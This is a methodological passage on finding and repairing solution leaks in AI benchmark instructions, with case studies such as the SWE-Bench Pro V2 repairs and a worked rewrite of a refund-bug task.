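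Averaging over several models seems to reduce the problem. The five models used in MMGist's first step lost an average of 20.8 points between the original questions and the final set, compared with 20.3 for all 27 models tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places, more than any other model, but two of the five rose. An author can make the same comparison with held-out models that had similar scores before filtering, or repeat the filter without each model in turn. When Ahmed and colleagues left out one model at a time, the share of flagged questions fell from 46.1% to as low as 38.3%, so about 370 questions were flagged only because of one model.

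Which questions get flagged also depends on the method of selection. When Brown and colleagues replaced the small language model in their training test with another of similar size, only 59.7% of the 1,000 most suspicious questions stayed in that group. Readers therefore need to know which models an author used, what the exact rule for removal was, and how many questions it removed. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, does not report any of these for the step that removed questions models found too easy, so readers can't tell whether that step affected its rankings.

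## Rewriting leaky instructions and checking the rewrite

Rewriting a leaky item takes longer than dropping it because the author has to make a decision about every sentence, but it saves a task that may have taken a lot of work to build. The author first marks each sentence of the instruction as goal, required behaviour, interface or method. The author then deletes the method, but restates as required behaviour anything in the deleted text that a test depends on. Finally, people or models that haven't seen the original instruction check the rewrite.

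### Sorting the sentences

| Label | What the sentence tells the model | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What is wrong or missing | Keep it |
| Required behaviour | What the finished work must do | Keep it, unless the model should learn it from the input |
| Interface | How the tests reach the model's work | Keep only what the tests use |
| Method | Where or how to make the change | Delete it |

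The exception for behaviour matters most in translation, where the input already contains the behaviour, as the C file does with the 10,000-day rule. When a task adds a feature, the repository usually doesn't contain the new behaviour, so the instruction has to state it.

One sentence can contain several of these things. "Make the `parse` helper raise `InvalidDate` for a thirteenth month" includes a behaviour, a name that the tests may need and a place to put the code. Such a sentence is easier to label after it is split. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turn records of developers' conversations with coding agents into benchmark tasks. They write each instruction from the start as a list of single requirements, each citing the messages that support it. Requirements must come from what the developer asked for or explicitly approved.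 The model that writes the list uses the finished code only to check which of the requested behaviours the developer and agent completed.

Someone rewriting an old instruction could add the same kind of citation to each sentence. A sentence that comes only from the reference solution probably describes the method or gives a name that the tests need. Sentences from other sources can also reveal the method, because a developer may have approved a plan that describes exactly how to write the code. Lu and colleagues therefore have a separate model check that the list is complete and leaves the implementation open. Of 336 drafts, 27 still failed after two rounds of revision.

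What the writer can see also matters. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), an agent reads the tests and the vulnerable project, but never the fix, and summarizes how the tests reach the code (through a command or a web route, for example). The summary must leave out expected results, which the agent could learn from the tests. In *SWE-GPU-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead let a language model see the fix while it writes the instruction. They forbid it to name changed files, internal functions or editing steps unless the tests require them, and people then check every task for leaks. This ban is close to the "delete the method" rule, but the reviewers probably have more leaks to catch than if the model had never seen the fix.

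### How engineers repaired SWE-Bench Pro

The most detailed account of such repairs covers SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Dan and colleagues released in October 2026. They started with the original benchmark's 731 public tasks. In one audit, a language model compared each instruction with the list of tests and the reference solution, without running any code. It checked for six kinds of fault, including requirements that appeared only in the tests and details copied into the instruction from the tests or the solution. Long requirements sections were a warning sign. After a person reviewed the results, 161 tasks had warnings.

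In a second audit, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and a judge model classified each failure as caused by the model or by the task. This added 39 tasks, for a total of 200. Dan and colleagues recommend this use of strong agents as auditors because some faults appear only when a reasonable solution fails. But auditing failures is a poor way to find leaks, since a leak helps a model pass.

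Twenty-three contracted engineers then spent 404 hours on the warnings, or about two hours for each flagged task. They followed the rule that if the reference solution adds a behaviour that a hidden test checks, the instruction must state that behaviour, but not how the solution implements it. They recorded whether each warning was correct, with the file and line that supported their decision. They didn't change tests to fit an instruction or rewrite correct instructions to match faulty tests.

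One leaky instruction, for the encrypted email program Tutanota, was to update the `try`-`catch` block (code that handles errors) around `aes256Decrypt` in the function `decrypt`. This gives away the method because it identifies where to edit and what kind of edit to make. The repaired instruction describes what should happen to an error. A `CryptoError` raised by the cryptography library must surface as the application's own `CryptoError`, which the code that handles credentials converts to a `KeyPermanentlyInvalidatedError`.

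The model now has to find where the program lets the wrong error through. The new text still contains hints, since it traces the error through three stages and mentions the credentials code. But a developer would need to know which error should come out at the end, and the old text didn't make that clear. Deleting the old sentence without replacing it would have removed the leak but made the task unfair.

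If a test checks how the developers happened to write their code, no wording of the instructions is both fair and free of leaks, so Dan and colleagues discarded tasks with such tests.

The researchers repaired 18 of the 22 tasks whose main fault was leakage and discarded the other 4. They repaired 119 of the 141 tasks whose main fault was unstated requirements and discarded the other 22. Most of those 119 repairs were short additions, such as an exact value, a string or a function signature, so the researchers added detail to far more instructions than they removed it from. They also reworded another 15 instructions or added implementation detail to them, though by their own account these changes fixed no fault. Some of the added detail could be new leaks.

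This helps to explain why scores rose. Dan and colleagues report on 27 repaired instructions. Before the repairs, every configuration had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the leading systems now solve 15. One is the vuls task, whose instruction now says to remove the `.app` ending.

The published scores don't separate out the 18 tasks whose leaky instructions were repaired, but Claude Opus 5 failed only 4 of the 642 tasks in the new version, so it must have solved at least 14 of the 18 without the deleted text. It may have worked out the missing details, or it may have remembered them, because the fixes were public before the tested models came out. Weaker models may have depended on the deleted text much more, but the scores can't show whether they did.

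### What the rejected warnings say about automatic detection

The engineers rejected 26 warnings about leaked solutions. If the only other tasks with such warnings were the 22 whose main fault was leakage, the engineers accepted 22 of 48, or fewer than half. The true share may differ somewhat, because a task with several faults counts only under its main one.

The automatic audits reported too many leaks but seem to have missed most of the unstated requirements. Only 25 of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements came from audit warnings that the engineers confirmed, and the other 94 came from a final review of the whole benchmark. However, the final reviewers may also have added details that a good model could have inferred.

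This pattern makes sense because a missing requirement leaves no words in the instruction to find. A suspected leak does, but the same words, such as a function name, can be a leak in one task and necessary in another. Telling which requires knowing what the tests use, what the repository reveals and what the benchmark is meant to measure. OpenAI argues that better models are making such flaws easier to find because they can inspect instructions, tests and solutions in more depth. That may be true of leaks too, but a model that compares texts without running anything has limited evidence.

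The 26 rejections don't prove that those instructions were free of leaks. An experienced engineer may consider a detail obvious even if a model would have struggled to find it. Running a model without the repository on those 26 tasks would have given some independent evidence, but Dan and colleagues don't report doing this. It is also unclear how many leaks nobody noticed. The final review covered every task, but none of its 116 instruction edits counts as a leakage repair. Either the audit had already found all the leaks, or the reviewers were mainly looking for missing information.

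An automatic warning is still useful as a place to start reading, especially if it quotes the suspicious sentence, the matching part of the reference solution and any test that depends on it, so that an engineer can check the claim quickly. For now, a person needs to make the final decision. Terminal-Bench 3.0 also has experts review its tasks for too much and too little detail.

### Checking that the rewrite is sufficient

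After one engineer edited a SWE-Bench Pro instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the reference solution implemented the edited version. Dan and colleagues kept the edit only if this implementation passed the hidden tests. They call this blind re-implementation, and it is a good check because the person who made the edit knows the answer and can easily overlook a missing fact.

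A pass shows that the instruction and repository together contain enough information for a competent developer, but not that the leak is gone. The original Tutanota instruction might well have passed too, since an engineer who knows which block to edit has an easier job. Dan and colleagues discarded four leaky tasks, all of which had already been repaired, and don't say why.

The check can bring a leak back. If the second engineer fails, the editor will naturally want to add a sentence, and will be looking at the reference solution while writing it. The C program descriptions discussed earlier gained details of the algorithm this way. *AfterVibe* (2026) automates a similar loop. When a coding agent fails to recreate a change from a written specification, another model compares the failed attempt with the real code and rewrites the specification. Its prompt warns against requiring one particular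 implementation, but the system keeps the highest-scoring specification, and one that gives away the code would score very well.

Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) remove hints and add facts in separate stages in *Longtail-SWE*, a benchmark covering 13 programming languages that other coding benchmarks mostly neglect. An agent first replaces any implementation hints in the original bug report with the word "HIDDEN" in brackets and leaves the other text alone. In the repair stage, another agent can then add clarifications in a separate section, but it can't change the original text or restore what the first agent hid.

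This makes every change easy to review, but a hint the first agent missed stays in place throughout the repair stage, which averaged 4.2 rounds per task. A visible gap can also be a clue. For example, "Move the check from HIDDEN to HIDDEN" still reveals that the fix is to move a check.

If only the tests change, Dobrovolskii and colleagues run the new tests on the solutions they already have. If the instruction changes, they need new attempts, because a solution written from the old text can't show whether the new text is sufficient. Similarly, an engineer who failed because of a missing fact and then learned it can't do the next blind check.

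### Checking that the rewrite no longer leaks

To check whether the leak is gone, the author needs to run the model without the task input, once each with the old instruction, the new instruction and the goal alone. If the rewrite worked, the results for the new instruction and the goal alone should be close.

For repository tasks, the author can ask a model for the cause, the file and the function instead of a working fix. The old Tutanota instruction states most of this. A model given the new one might guess that some function should catch one error and raise another, but it would also have to guess which function unless it remembered the repository.

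Together, the two checks help identify what is wrong with an instruction. An instruction that passes the blind re-implementation but leaks the answer without the input has too much detail. One that fails the re-implementation and doesn't leak probably has too little. One that fails the re-implementation and still leaks has the wrong kind of detail, such as the location of the edit but not the error that the tests expect.

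### Leaving the consequences in the picture

Sometimes deleting a sentence isn't enough to make a task depend on its input, and the author has to redesign the request. The author can ask for one change and leave the model to work out what else must change as a result. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Pixels or Code?* with VAO-Bench, a set of 1,573 tasks that each give a model a picture of a chart, diagram, webpage or similar document and a short instruction to edit it.

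In one example, a dashboard shows measurements of 42, 74, 86 and 95, with a warning for any above 80. The instruction is to change the threshold from 80 to 90. The 86 should then lose its warning, and the number of alerts should fall from two to one. The instruction mentions neither consequence, but the model being tested can work out both from the picture. While the tasks were being built, a model checked that each expected consequence had visible support, and five people later screened the tasks.

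The researchers then tested instructions that include the consequences of a change. One short instruction changes the minimum order threshold on a sales dashboard from $50 to $40. The expanded version also gives the two orders that are no longer at risk, the revenue still at risk ($38.50 instead of $126.50) and the number of orders still at risk (one instead of three). A model given this version doesn't have to compare any orders with the threshold or add anything up.

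They ran 316 tasks with both kinds of instruction. GPT-Image-2 edits the picture directly, and DeepSeek-Flash writes code that draws a new one. Each score is the share of required points that the model got right.

| Model and what it received | Requested edits | Consequences | Content to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2, short instruction | 0.733 | 0.551 | 0.908 |
| GPT-Image-2, expanded instruction | 0.916 | 0.868 | 0.928 |
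| DeepSeek-Flash, short instruction | 0.798 | 0.652 | 0.842 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, short instruction and source code | 0.828 | 0.696 | 0.959 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, expanded instruction | 0.919 | 0.886 | 0.821 |

Every condition included the picture. With the expanded instructions, GPT-Image-2 would have scored 0.868 instead of 0.551 on a measure of whether it can infer consequences. The expanded instructions raised DeepSeek-Flash's score on the same measure by 0.234, while the source code of the original picture raised it by only 0.044.

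Guo and colleagues conclude that inferring unstated consequences is a central difficulty for these models. That seems right, but it may not explain the whole gain. The expanded instruction eliminated about 70% of GPT-Image-2's errors on consequences and nearly 70% of its errors on the edits that the short instruction requested. The expansion drew on the benchmark's records of the objects and changes involved, so it probably made the request clearer too.

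The design also doesn't help with tasks that have no consequences to score, which include 592 of the 600 tasks labelled easy. A model still needs the picture for most of these, because it has to preserve everything else, but they don't test whether it can work out what else should change. Authors who use this approach should therefore report the score for consequences separately.

The author can also check that the consequences depend on the picture by giving a model only the short instruction and asking it to list everything that should change. For the sales dashboard, the model might guess that some orders would no longer be at risk, but it couldn't identify which ones or calculate the new total.

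### Moving facts into the environment

The other approach is to move a fact from the instruction to somewhere the model has to look. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) did this with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 to make their Task Alignment Benchmark. They shortened each instruction, keeping its goal, until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer solve the task from the instruction alone. Then they put the missing information somewhere agents naturally read while working, such as a comment in a source file, without mentioning that place in the instruction.

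For a task about recovering a deleted password, for example, they removed the password's length, known beginning and end, and possible characters. A model needs some of these details to identify the password, so they aren't leaks in the original task. The aim was to test how agents use information they find, but the same method could help an author whose instruction contains a fact the model is supposed to discover.

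All ten models completed fewer tasks afterwards. GPT-5.5 fell from 73% to 62% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 70% to 56%. The other drops ranged from 2 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 16 for MiniMax M2.7.

Much of this drop may have come from models not finding the information, which appeared in only 88% of GPT-5.5's attempts. If GPT-5.5 had solved its usual 73% of tasks when it saw the information and none when it didn't, it would have completed about 64% overall, close to the actual 62%. The researchers had also put an unrelated request beside each missing fact, which may have distracted some models. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much the original instructions gave away.

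In six tasks, Opus 4.7 still succeeded after the researchers cut 75–95% of the instruction's text. One instruction became "Fix the proof in plus_comm.v." Evidently, the model could work out the rest from the file or had already learned it. But a failure with the shortened instruction is weaker evidence that the deleted information was necessary. Opus 4.7 failed about 30% of attempts even with the full instructions, so on the harder tasks it could fail for other reasons. An author should therefore try the shortened instruction several times, and only on tasks the model can solve with the full one.

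Moving information from the instruction into the environment is also easy to get wrong. The researchers reran the original solution to confirm that it still worked, and four people reviewed every task. Even so, 60 of the 89 tasks needed at least one revision. Reviewers most often questioned whether the information in the environment matched what had been removed from the instruction.

The new location should be where a developer would expect to find that kind of fact. A port number belongs in a configuration file, and a naming convention belongs in the contributor guide. When Mavali and colleagues couldn't find a suitable file, they made a common command such as `ls` print the information the first time the agent ran it. This worked for their purpose, but in an ordinary coding benchmark it would mostly test whether the model acts on odd messages.

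### A worked rewrite

Suppose a benchmark includes the repository of a swimming school's booking website. Members who cancel less than 24 hours before a lesson shouldn't get a refund. The website compares the lesson's local time with the current time in UTC, the international reference time. During the British summer, local time is an hour ahead of UTC, so the website overstates the notice by an hour. A member who cancels 23 and a half hours before a lesson gets a refund by mistake.

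The benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can find and fix bugs. The task has twelve hidden tests and a six-sentence instruction.

| Original sentence | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Members who cancel a lesson late sometimes get a refund. | Goal | Keep |
| Anyone who cancels less than 24 hours before the lesson must get no refund. | Behaviour | Keep |
| The function `refund_due` in `billing/refunds.py` compares local time with UTC. | Method | Delete |
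| Convert both times with a new helper called `to_utc`. | Method | Delete, since no test uses the helper |
| Put the calculation in a new function, `hours_until(lesson, now)`, in `billing/times.py`. | Interface | Keep, since three tests call it |
| Catch the `ValueError` in `refund_due` if the lesson has started, and return 0. | Method and behaviour | Restate, since one test depends on the result |

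The last sentence becomes "Cancelling after the lesson has started must give no refund and must not cause an error." The first rewrite has four sentences, one for the goal, two for behaviours and one for the new function.

The author gives this version and the repository to a developer who has seen neither the original instruction nor the solution. The developer's code passes eleven of the twelve tests. The failing test requires `hours_until` to return 23.5, but the developer rounded the result down to 23. Nothing in the instruction or the repository suggested that the function should return fractions of an hour, so the author adds this requirement. A second developer, who knows nothing about the first attempt, then writes code that passes all twelve tests, so the instruction is now sufficient.

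Next, the author gives a model each version 20 times, without the repository, and asks what is causing the bug. An answer counts as correct if it identifies the mix-up between local time and UTC.

| Instruction, without the repository | Correct cause |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 20 |
| First rewrite | 13 of 20 |
| Goal sentence only | 4 of 20 |

The rewrite still leaks the answer, because asking for a function that calculates the hours until a lesson suggests that the existing calculation is wrong, and time zones are a common cause of such errors. The blind check couldn't have revealed this leak, because the hint made the developers' work easier.

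The author wrote the three tests, so they can change them to call `refund_due` instead, an existing function that the model can find in the repository. The author then deletes the sentence about `hours_until` and the requirement about fractions. Without the repository, the model now names the correct cause in 5 of 20 runs, about the same as with the goal alone. Those 5 are probably educated guesses that an experienced programmer would also make. If the tests had come from the original project and the author didn't want to change them, they would have had to either accept and document the hint or drop the task.

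The instruction is shorter than the one the second developer used, so a third developer has to try it. This developer passes all the tests.

Finally, the author runs the model with the repository. It solves the task in 20 of 20 runs with the original instruction and 15 of 20 with the final one. The author expected a drop after removing the leak, but missing information could also cause one, so the author reads the five failures. Four are real mistakes because the model changed the limit from 24 hours to 25, which hides the bug in summer and refuses valid refunds in winter. In the fifth, the model fixed the bug but returned the refund as the text "0.00", which the website displays correctly, and the test accepted only the number 0. The author changes that test to accept both and runs it on the saved solutions. The model doesn't need to attempt the task again, because the instruction hasn't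 changed.
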